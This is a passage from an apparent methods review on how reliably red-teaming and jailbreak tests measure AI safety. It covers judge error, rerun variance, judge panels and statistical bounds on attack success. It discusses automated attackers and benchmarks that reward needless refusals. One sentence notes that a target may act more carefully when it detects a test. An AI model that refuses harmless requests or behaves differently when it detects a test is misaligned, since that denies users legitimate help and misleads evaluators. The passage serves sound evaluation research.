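Every closed frontier model in the study outscored every attacker, and at the widest gaps no attack success rate exceeded 20%. The curve therefore predicts a low success rate when a new model is tested with an old attacker, even if the new model's safeguards are no better. However, four early Llama models resisted attackers much more capable than themselves, so a low rate against a strong attacker can reflect real protection. The rates also include any false positives that the classifier made over 25 attempts.

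When Panfilov and colleagues changed only the model that scored attempts during the search, the any-of-25 rate hardly changed. The success rate of the single top-ranked prompt rose with the scoring model's capability, because more capable models picked better prompts. A tester who submits only the top-ranked prompt may therefore miss weaknesses that the attacker has already found.

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) also changed the attacker while keeping the targets and judges fixed. They tested faithfulness, meaning whether a target's answers stick to a given text, so the size of the attacker's effect may not carry over to harmful requests. Eight attackers each wrote 1,500 questions about the same 500 passages.

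| Target | Lowest success rate (95% interval) | Highest success rate (95% interval) | Average over eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% (1.8% to 3.4%) | 10.3% (8.8% to 11.9%) | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% (1.1% to 2.5%) | 13.0% (11.4% to 14.8%) | 5.4% |

The choice of attacker also affected which target looked better. Six attackers had less success against the larger target and two had more, although most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

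The most successful attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest, which breaks the pattern that more capable models attack better. The different task may explain this, but judge error may also contribute. Three models decided by majority vote whether an answer was unfaithful, and their F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.325. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so at least one of them was 0.325 or lower. If Phi-3.5-mini wrote confusing questions, the judges may have flagged more good answers to them. Alotaibi and colleagues produced no human labels that could test this, so the nearly eightfold range for the larger target may combine differences in skill with differences in judge error.

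A comparison of targets is also unfair if they receive different numbers of attempts. This can happen unintentionally, for example when one provider limits traffic or the attacker refuses more often with one target. A fair comparison uses the number of attacks that reached each target.

### Rewrites that soften the request

When an attacker rewrites a request, the new version may be milder than the original. In the earlier stand-in for a safety test, the target must not explain how to fold a paper crane. If the attacker replaces the request with a question about the history of paper folding, the target can answer fully without explaining any folds. A judge that sees the rewritten request but not the original will record a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues define success against the original request, however much the attacker has changed it, so by their definition the attack failed.

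Suppose an attacker softens 30 of 100 requests when rewriting them. The target answers all 30 and complies with 5 of the other 70. The measured success rate is 35% if the judge compares the answers with the rewritten requests and 5% if it compares them with the originals. The 5% still understates the success rate of the attacks that kept their goal, which was 5 of 70, or 7%. Using the original requests removes the false positives, but the 30 softened attempts are still wasted. A tester can estimate the share of wasted attempts by having people compare a sample of rewritten requests with the originals.

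The judges in *ADVERSA* scored each reply against the original goal, which protects against this error. But they received only the current reply, so if a target spread its help over several replies, each one might score too low to count as a jailbreak.

### Requests that were never harmful

The original request may itself be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" requests and found only one clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, a request for how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3 refused it. If a target model refused that request and answered the other nine, which were borderline or clearly allowed, the attack success rate would be 90%.

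Most of the other requests were questions about whether the target *could* do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying. The target could answer such a question without doing the work. When asked whether it could write campaign materials for particular demographic groups, Llama 3 offered to help, asked for details and treated the question as one about marketing. So many of the requests were borderline because the policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, which might or might not cover general advice.

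The same benchmark's adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The benchmark's paper reported success rates of 80% to 94% for unaltered requests in some categories, including that one.

A more accurate judge would not correct this, because it may be right that the target complied. If a share *h* of the requests is harmless and the target answers all of those, then

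reported rate = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*

where *a* is the true success rate on the harmful ones. With *h* at 20% and *a* at 5%, the reported rate is 24%. A target that was equally weak on the harmful requests but also refused every harmless one would score 4%, so the test would reward needless refusals.

Comparisons between categories are also unreliable when nobody has matched the difficulty of their requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

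### When no attack succeeds

A test that finds nothing still puts a limit on how often the same kind of attack would succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, works out how much such a result shows. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *q* of producing a flagged success, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

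upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts with no flagged success, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%.

This bound applies to the flagged rate, and the judge may have missed some successes. The flagged rate is at least TPR × *a*, so dividing the bound by the TPR gives a bound on the true rate. If the judge catches 70% of successes, the bound on the true rate is 0.99% / 0.70, or about 1.4%. With the 56% that Wan and colleagues measured for the HarmBench classifier on GCG responses, it would be 1.8%. False positives could only have added flags, so ignoring them makes the bound more conservative.

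Detecting rarer failures takes many more attempts. Kaur calculates that if a model fails 1% of the time, a test needs 299 attempts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At that lower rate, a test with 520 attempts, one for each AdvBench request, would find no failures 59% of the time.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten versions of each of 30 requests, with a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same request. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent attempts. The bound on the flagged rate rises to roughly 1.9%, and the bound on the true rate rises to 2.7% with the 70% judge. Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation and recommends modeling the clustering directly.

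When an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, the whole conversation counts as one trial. In *ADVERSA*, none of the three ten-round conversations with the privacy goal produced a jailbreak. The upper bound on the jailbreak rate would be about 10% if the 30 rounds were independent trials, but it is 63% when each conversation counts as one trial. Even the 63% figure pools results from three different targets.

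These bounds apply only to attacks from the same attacker on the same kind of request. A more capable attacker could succeed often on a target that withstood 300 attempts from a weak one. To find out how informative a failed attack is, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacker on a model known to have the weakness. She writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the attacker succeeds on them.

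For a failed campaign to be good evidence of safety, the attacker must succeed often on the control and less often on acceptably safe models. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attacker breaks unsafe models in 90% of campaigns and acceptable ones in 10%, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the attacker breaks acceptable models in 85% of campaigns, the ratio is only 1.5. If a weak attacker breaks unsafe models in 5% of campaigns and acceptable ones in 1%, the ratio is 1.04, and a failed campaign is almost no evidence of safety. The success rate on the control can also overstate how well the attacker would do on an equally unsafe target, if that target behaves more carefully when it detects a test.

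## How much does the score change when the same test is run again?

In Beyer and colleagues' example, 75 successes on 150 requests give a rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The interval comes from a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, which is how much the rate would typically vary if testers kept drawing 150 new requests of the same kind. Two such tests of the same target would differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20. Some jailbreak studies use only 40 or 50 requests. With 50, a measured rate of 50% has an interval from 36% to 64%.

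Most reruns keep the same requests, so the score changes only through chance in the attacker, the target and the judge. If request *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of producing a recorded success, and the requests vary independently, the variance of the success rate between reruns is

(1/*n*²) × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

In each row of this table, the average success rate is 50%.

| Chance of a recorded success | Standard deviation, same 150 requests | Standard deviation, new 150 requests |
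|---|---|---|
| 50% on every request | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 90% on half, 10% on the rest | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 0 points | 4.1 points |

In the last row, every rerun gives exactly 50%, but a different set of 150 requests could easily give 45% or 55%. So stable reruns are not evidence that a score would hold for other requests.

Beyer and colleagues write that the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. One reason they give is that real requests may differ from those in the test, and such a mismatch does add uncertainty. Their other reason is that the target samples its responses at random, but the 4.1 points already include this randomness as long as each request gets one independent response.

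### The target

A model's temperature sets how randomly it chooses tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable one. The random choices start from a number called the seed.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often changing the temperature or random seed changes whether a model refuses a request. He sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if a model's five responses to it at one temperature do not all get the same label.

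| Temperature | Requests that flip, average of four models | Lowest and highest model | Single run matches the five-run majority, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% to 12.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% to 17.6% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% to 20.1% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 12.6% to 23.6% | 90.3% |

The last column comes from a separate analysis with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Larsen pooled all 20 responses to each request and found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. He concludes that a single run misclassifies about 7.5% of requests.

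This does not mean that the success rate is off by 7.5 points. Suppose a target complied with each request 30% of the time. The majority label over 20 runs would be "refusal" for nearly every request, and a single run would contradict it on about 30% of them. But the single run would give a success rate of about 30%, the correct single-attempt rate, while the majority labels would give a rate near zero. Repeated runs help identify requests that a target sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses, but a majority vote hides how often it complies.

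Flips also partly cancel out, because some requests flip towards compliance and others away from it. At temperature 1, an average of 5.8% of responses had a different label from the most common one for their request. With that much disagreement, the success rate in a test of 150 such requests, with one response to each, would have a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points between reruns.

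Some of the flips involve partial compliance, which many tests don't record separately. With three labels (compliance, partial compliance and refusal), 24.9% of requests flipped across all 20 responses. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

The scatter would probably be larger in a jailbreak test, because Larsen's requests were unaltered and the models firmly refused most of them. A jailbreak that gives a model an even chance of refusing requests it would otherwise certainly refuse moves the test closer to the first row of the earlier table. All four models are also small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as unstable.

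Instability also depends on the subject of the request. Larsen found requests for copyrighted text by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable. He suggests that models respond less consistently where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. The size of the difference is uncertain, because his percentages imply 132 unstable requests in three categories alone, but his highest total for any model across all categories is about 125.

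### The attacker

When the attacker writes new messages on each run, the target faces a different test. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, four models each tried 100 times to break into the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. The attack succeeded completely in 85 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 61 with Claude Sonnet 4, 56 with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Qwen2.5-coder 14B.

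With GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, two runs chosen at random would have had different outcomes about half the time, and ten runs would usually have produced between three and eight successes. Earlier work on such attacks typically used only one to ten runs per model, according to a survey the study cites. Even with 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

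These calculations assume that conditions stay the same, but for Claude they changed. Its success rate on one of the three services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50, probably because of the overload at Claude's provider. A tester who stopped after the first 50 runs would have calculated an interval of roughly 71% to 92%, which excludes 54%. Runs close together in time can be affected by the same fault, so the variation among them can understate how much a score would change a week later.

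The attackers' settings in the study also differed by accident. The program set the temperature to 0.3 for three models but left it unset for Claude, which ran at its provider's default of 1. The study's results therefore can't show whether Claude is naturally a more or less consistent attacker than the others.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores varied in a conversational test where GPT-5.4 plays a fraudster who tries to talk an AI agent into sending money or revealing private information. The researchers repeated parts of the test three times with identical settings, using three targets and two groups of tasks. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1.

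Those groups were very small. The reported means and standard deviations are consistent with groups of ten and six tasks, in which one task would change a rate by 10 or 17 points. If tasks vary independently, the scatter shrinks with the square root of their number, so 7.1 points in these small groups would become between 1 and 2 points on the full set of 160 tasks in one language. That supports the researchers' view that their overall scores are fairly stable, but it is still enough scatter to affect close rankings. On the Chinese tasks, GPT-6 had a success rate of 16.9% and GPT-5.4 had 18.1%, a difference of two tasks, so a rerun could reverse their order.

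Three repeats give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. One of the six combinations gave the same rate all three times, but that can easily happen by chance with only six tasks.

He and colleagues attribute all of the variation to the attacker. A program determines success from a log of the agent's actions, so the variation can't come from a judge. But the targets are language models too, and their replies can vary even when the attacker's message does not. Measuring how much variation comes from each would require repeating the attacker and the target separately.

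### The judge

Most research on whether judges repeat their verdicts concerns general tasks, not safety. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict on that question. The two judges' most common verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%).

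Each judge was almost perfectly consistent on many questions, but on eight of the 29, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. Yagubyan had chosen pairs of good answers that were close in quality, so verdicts should be steadier when one answer is clearly better. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats. A judge biased towards the first answer would change its verdict when the order changed, so the 13.6% may include some of this bias as well as random variation.

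In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B when the judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared two chatbot conversations. In the comparison task, even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases.

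Individual verdicts varied much more than the totals. On the summaries, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 2 points for Llama 3.1, despite its alpha of 0.33, and 0.3 points for Qwen3-32B. A test that reports only an average can therefore look repeatable even when the judge often gives different verdicts on the same response.

Larsen's data give a small but direct measure of this noise in a safety test. Some of the 20 responses to a request were identical, so any difference in their labels came from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of the pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and to 3.61% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. For a test with 150 responses, the higher figure corresponds to a standard deviation of at most about 1 percentage point in the success rate.

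This is far less variation than on the general tasks, probably because plain refusals are easy to label. Targets are also more likely to repeat a stock refusal word for word than a long, borderline answer. Borderline answers, which determine a jailbreak score, could therefore be much noisier.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where it never chooses at random and so should in theory always give the same output. Larsen found that all five responses at temperature zero were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and for only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. Anthropic's documentation, which *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* quotes, also warns that results at temperature zero are not fully deterministic.

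Larsen thinks rounding is the likely cause, although he did not test this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

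Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. A different order can change the rounding slightly, which can put a different token first when two tokens have almost the same probability. Each later token depends on the text so far, so one different token can lead to a different response.

Most differences between repeated responses don't change the label. Qwen 2.5 7B's five responses were not all identical for 82.4% of requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%, or 81 requests. For at least nine of those 81, all five responses were identical, so the judge alone caused the change. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.

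Setting a judge's temperature to zero reduces its inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's tests, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts evenly.

Haldar and Hockenmaier give only weak evidence for their claim that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. Accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points for the three judges, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs with sampling on raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is a better reason to keep some randomness and repeat the judgment.

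### Rerunning a test and rebuilding it

A rerun uses the same code and settings, so it repeats every choice the tester made when writing them. Another laboratory that builds the test from a published description will make some of those choices differently.

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect with one attack, GCG, and one target, Llama 3.1 8B. They built several versions of the test that a competent researcher might have written, varying the template that wraps the user's message, the rule for excluding text that a real user could not send, and the model's numerical precision. The any-of-*k* success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

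Chance may account for part of the 14-point range. If five identical versions each ran on 100 new requests, the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 10 points on average. The fall to 47% is much too large to be due to chance.

Some differences come from mistakes. In a test of the same attack on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single space character lowered the success rate by 28%. Beyer and colleagues point out that such errors are hard to find because they raise no warning and the space usually disappears from the printed text. Rerunning the faulty program would reproduce the low score.

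Rewording the judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. Yagubyan reworded a judge prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with each of his two judges. The most common verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Measured instability also depends on which model is the judge. Larsen found that 27.3% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B flipped across all 20 responses when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge, and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B was.

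An interval calculated from reruns covers only the variation within one implementation. Two laboratories could report 71% and 85% for what they describe as the same attack, each with a narrow interval, and both could be correct about the version they ran.

### When a judge repeats itself and is still wrong

Rerunning a judge measures its variance but not its bias. Word matching is the extreme case, and language-model judges can have the same fault.

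Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, used one set of responses to measure both how consistent judge models are and how well they agree with people. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to general questions, and nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100. Two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then scored every answer three times with the same scoring guide.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
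|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average rating | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama 3 8B was the more consistent judge but the less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters does not explain this gap between consistency and accuracy, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. The judges were small and the questions were general, so the figures don't apply to safety tests. However, the same gap can occur with any judge that has a steady bias.

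Larsen used the majority of a judge's own labels as the reference verdict, without human labels, so the 92.5% measures how well a single run predicts that majority. If the judge consistently mistook a certain kind of response for a refusal, a single run could match the majority perfectly and both would be wrong.

When a judge gives the same response different labels on two runs, at least one of the labels is wrong. If a share *D* of repeated pairs disagree, the judge's average error rate is therefore at least *D*/2, the same lower bound that applies to disagreement between two judges. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on the identical Qwen 2.5 responses, *D* was 3.61%, so at least 1.8% of its labels on them were wrong.

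## Which part of the pipeline adds most noise, and do more judges help?

Variance decomposition helps a tester with a fixed budget choose between more requests, more judges and more reruns. Repeating one step of a test shows how much that step varies. In a variance decomposition, the tester instead runs a small pilot that varies several parts of the test at once, estimates how much each part adds to the variation in the results, and uses the estimates to predict the error of larger tests.

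### Why more requests cannot remove judge variation

In a crossed pilot, every judge scores every response several times with every version of the judge's prompt. Suppose three judges score the same 100 responses. If they flag 20, 30 and 40, they differ in strictness. If each flags 30 but they pick different ones, they are equally strict but disagree about particular responses (judge-by-item disagreement). If a judge's verdict changes when it scores the same response with the same prompt again, that is repetition noise. Judges' averages also differ slightly by chance, so the analysis estimates how much of the difference is due to chance and subtracts it.

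For a score averaged over *n* requests, *M* judges and *R* repeated verdicts, a simplified projection is

variance = *V*(request)/*n* + *V*(judge)/*M* + *V*(request × judge)/(*n* × *M*) + *V*(repeat)/(*n* × *M* × *R*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the average over all suitable requests and judges. The judge term does not contain *n*, so adding requests does not change it.

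Suppose that, with *n* requests, the requests contribute 0.4/√*n* to the standard error and the choice of judge contributes 0.05. Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error with one judge is √(0.16/*n* + 0.0025). With *M* judges, it is √(0.16/*n* + 0.0025/*M*).

| Requests | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.050 |
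| 100 | 5 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.023 |

Five judges on 100 requests give 500 verdicts and a smaller error than one judge on 10,000 requests.

A judge's strictness is a bias for a tester who always uses that judge, but a decomposition counts it as variance because another tester could reasonably have chosen a different one. Ordinary confidence intervals leave this variation out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested such intervals on comparisons of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons scored by one judge with one prompt, the 95% interval contained the average over all the study's judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Adding comparisons lowered that percentage because the interval narrowed around one judge's result.

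Using several judges need not take more verdicts than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates the judges, so that each response gets one verdict and every judge handles an equal share. In the example above, rotating five judges over 10,000 requests would bring the standard error to about 0.023 with 10,000 verdicts instead of 50,000.

They tested rotation on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, by ranking five models with five verdicts per question. When one randomly chosen judge gave all the verdicts, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials. Rotation reduced this to 20%. Because the full panel consisted of the same five judges, the trials show how well rotation recovers the panel's ranking, but not whether that ranking is right.

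When a test compares targets, a judge's general strictness matters less than a tendency to favour some targets' responses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this tendency on general questions, with 42 systems and nine judges. The study's measure of reliability is the share of variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it cannot exceed

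*V*(system) / (*V*(system) + *V*(system × judge))

On MT-Bench questions, this ceiling was 0.60. By the same formula, a second judge would raise it to 0.75. The ceiling also rose to 0.80 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. An estimate of judge variation therefore depends on which judges the pilot includes.

The ceiling was far higher, at 0.986, when judges compared two systems' answers directly instead of scoring each answer alone. However, the order of the answers biased these comparisons, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

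### Judges on a fixed set of safety responses

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which paid his salary for the work. He used 36 requests and the responses of four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Each item paired a request with one response, and dropping three refusals left 141 items. Three judges scored the items with five versions of the judge's prompt and eight repetitions.

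| Source of variation | Share of the variance in the average score |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge-by-item disagreement | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

Rewording the prompt hardly changed the average across judges and contributed less than 0.5% by itself. But it affected individual judges differently, which explains the 12.4%.

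Messing then projected the error of 360 possible designs. Compared with one judge, one prompt and no repetition, three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and lower the error by only another 5%.

The table's percentages appear to describe the full design, because assuming so reproduces the 49%. Working backward from them with Messing's formula gives rough figures for other changes. Using three judges with one prompt would cut the standard error by nearly 40% at three times the cost, while using one judge with three prompts would cut it by less than 20% at the same cost. Using nine times as many items, still with one judge and one prompt, would cut it by only about 10%.

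Three judges are too few to estimate judge variation precisely. The three judge-related sources together made up 73% of the variance, but that share ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time. Most responses were also easy to judge, since 94% were safe and disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline cases. The breakdown could differ in a jailbreak test with more borderline responses.

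### SimpleAudit varies the attacker too

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, built SimpleAudit, a tool in which an attacker model holds a short conversation with the target and a judge rates the severity of any failure. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 as targets, each in an ordinary version and an "abliterated" version that no longer tends to refuse. Four sizes served as attackers and judges, always at least as large as the target. They ran each combination ten times on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios.

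For each factor, Gautam and colleagues report partial eta-squared, which is

variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the attacker and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator, so they are not shares of a whole. The confidence intervals for the attacker and judge overlap, so it is unclear from the data which of the two matters more.

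The judge figure partly reflects judges that are too unreliable to use. The smallest judge gave a low or passing severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated high or critical. The two largest did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged the same conversations again.

Gautam and colleagues also measured how quickly scores settle as more runs are averaged. For ordinary targets, the typical deviation from the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points for one run to 0.9 points for nine. The 0.9 figure adds no evidence of stability, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by one-ninth of that run's own deviation, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. If the runs vary independently, a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the long-run average.

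Those deviations are for single scenarios, and an average over many scenarios varies less. In a later comparison on 36 scenarios, the 27B versions of Borealis and Gemma 3 each had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. That gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for each ten-run average and 2.2 points for the difference between the two averages. Borealis led by 6 points, so another ten runs would probably not reverse the order, though a different judge or attacker might.

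### Which effects cancel in a comparison?

Gautam and colleagues argue that the attacker matters more than the judge when a tester compares targets. Suppose an ordinary target scores 80 and an abliterated one 20. A judge that is 10 points stricter would score them 70 and 10, so the gap would still be 60. A stronger attacker might lower the ordinary target to 50 but the abliterated one only to 15, because it was already near the bottom. That would shrink the gap to 35.

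SimpleAudit's scores followed this pattern. Stronger attackers lowered the scores of ordinary targets, and with GPT-5 as the attacker, the differences between those targets nearly disappeared. The more reliable judges often differed in their severity ratings, but usually by one step, and they rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the attacker's capability to the targets'. This works for comparing targets, but a tester looking for a target's worst failures would want the strongest attacker.

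The eta-squared figures cannot settle the question. In the statistical model behind them, a given attacker or judge shifts every target's score equally, so the shifts cancel when one target's score is subtracted from another's. Only effects specific to a pairing, such as a judge being harsher on one target, change the difference, and the model includes those in unexplained variation. Gautam and colleagues say that they did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels. They have direct evidence that attackers change the gaps between targets, but weaker evidence that judges mostly don't. The jailbreak cases with unequal error rates show that judges sometimes do.

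### Why the two studies name different main sources

Messing found that the judge was the largest source of variation, while Gautam and colleagues found that the target was. The results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Messing's judges all read the same saved responses, so the attacker and the target's random choices could not add variation, and differences between the four models counted as differences between items. Gautam and colleagues generated new conversations for every run and changed the target on purpose. Their 0.52 for the target is signal rather than noise, because a safety test is supposed to detect differences between targets.

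The abliterated models made the targets more varied, but the target still had the largest effect without them. With ordinary targets only, partial eta-squared was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the attacker and 0.69 for the judge. Dividing each value by one minus itself gives them a common denominator. On that scale, the target's effect was 2.7 times the attacker's with both kinds of target and 2.2 times with ordinary targets only. In the ordinary-only analysis, the confidence intervals for target and attacker just overlap, so their order is less certain.

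The main gap in SimpleAudit's breakdown is that it doesn't estimate how much a different set of scenarios would change the scores, because all the runs used the same eight. In Messing's data, differences between items were the second-largest source of noise.

The order of these effects can also depend on what the judge rates. Gautam and colleagues ran the same analysis on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which rates conversations on 38 scales. On the scale for "concerning" behaviour, the target had the largest effect in every version of the analysis. On the scale for "admirable" behaviour, the judge had a larger effect than the target (partial eta-squared of 0.26 versus 0.20). A tester therefore needs a pilot with the same scoring guide and kinds of target as the real test.

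### What a panel of judges adds

Adding a second judge uses fewer tokens than running the test again, because the judge can read saved conversations. In SimpleAudit, the target used 48% of the tokens, the attacker 34% and the judge 18%. Another judge of the same size would add about 18% to the tokens used in a test, while a second run would double them.

Averaging scores across judges reduces the errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share. A crossed pilot cannot detect shared errors, because it measures only how much the judges differ. If every judge overstated the success rate by ten points, the estimated judge component would be zero.

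Measuring shared errors requires trusted labels. Researchers record which cases each judge gets wrong and calculate ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. A panel of *k* judges then carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than five.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made by running five small open models with two prompts each. The panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on a general dataset and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

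GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors were more strongly correlated. On 300 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the correlation (ρ) was 0.60, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that reads the pair correctly appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for their ten-judge panel, and ρ rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. That check is less informative about frontier judges on the general dataset. They were over 90% accurate there, so a few wrong labels could account for many of their apparent errors.

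*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is less open to this objection because each item had labels from 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five provided 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

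Because judges share errors, it is also wrong to count ten judges' votes on 100 requests as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs, each with ten votes, and tested whether the judges preferred one side. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

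### When the whole panel is wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement within a panel of red-teaming judges. If *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the Judge Concordance score is

1 + *p* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores only 0.19, so an average close to 1 means nearly every vote was unanimous.

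Schwinn and colleagues calculated the average score for each of their 100 harmful requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. The average of the judges' numerical scores also had no clear relationship with people's ratings, so averaging did not help much.

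They then tested whether the same responses mislead different judges. They set one judge aside, found the responses that all the others had misjudged, and measured that judge's accuracy on them. If errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. But one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and two others' fell to 30% and 23%. When exactly one of the other judges was right, the accuracy of the judge set aside was 34% to 45%.

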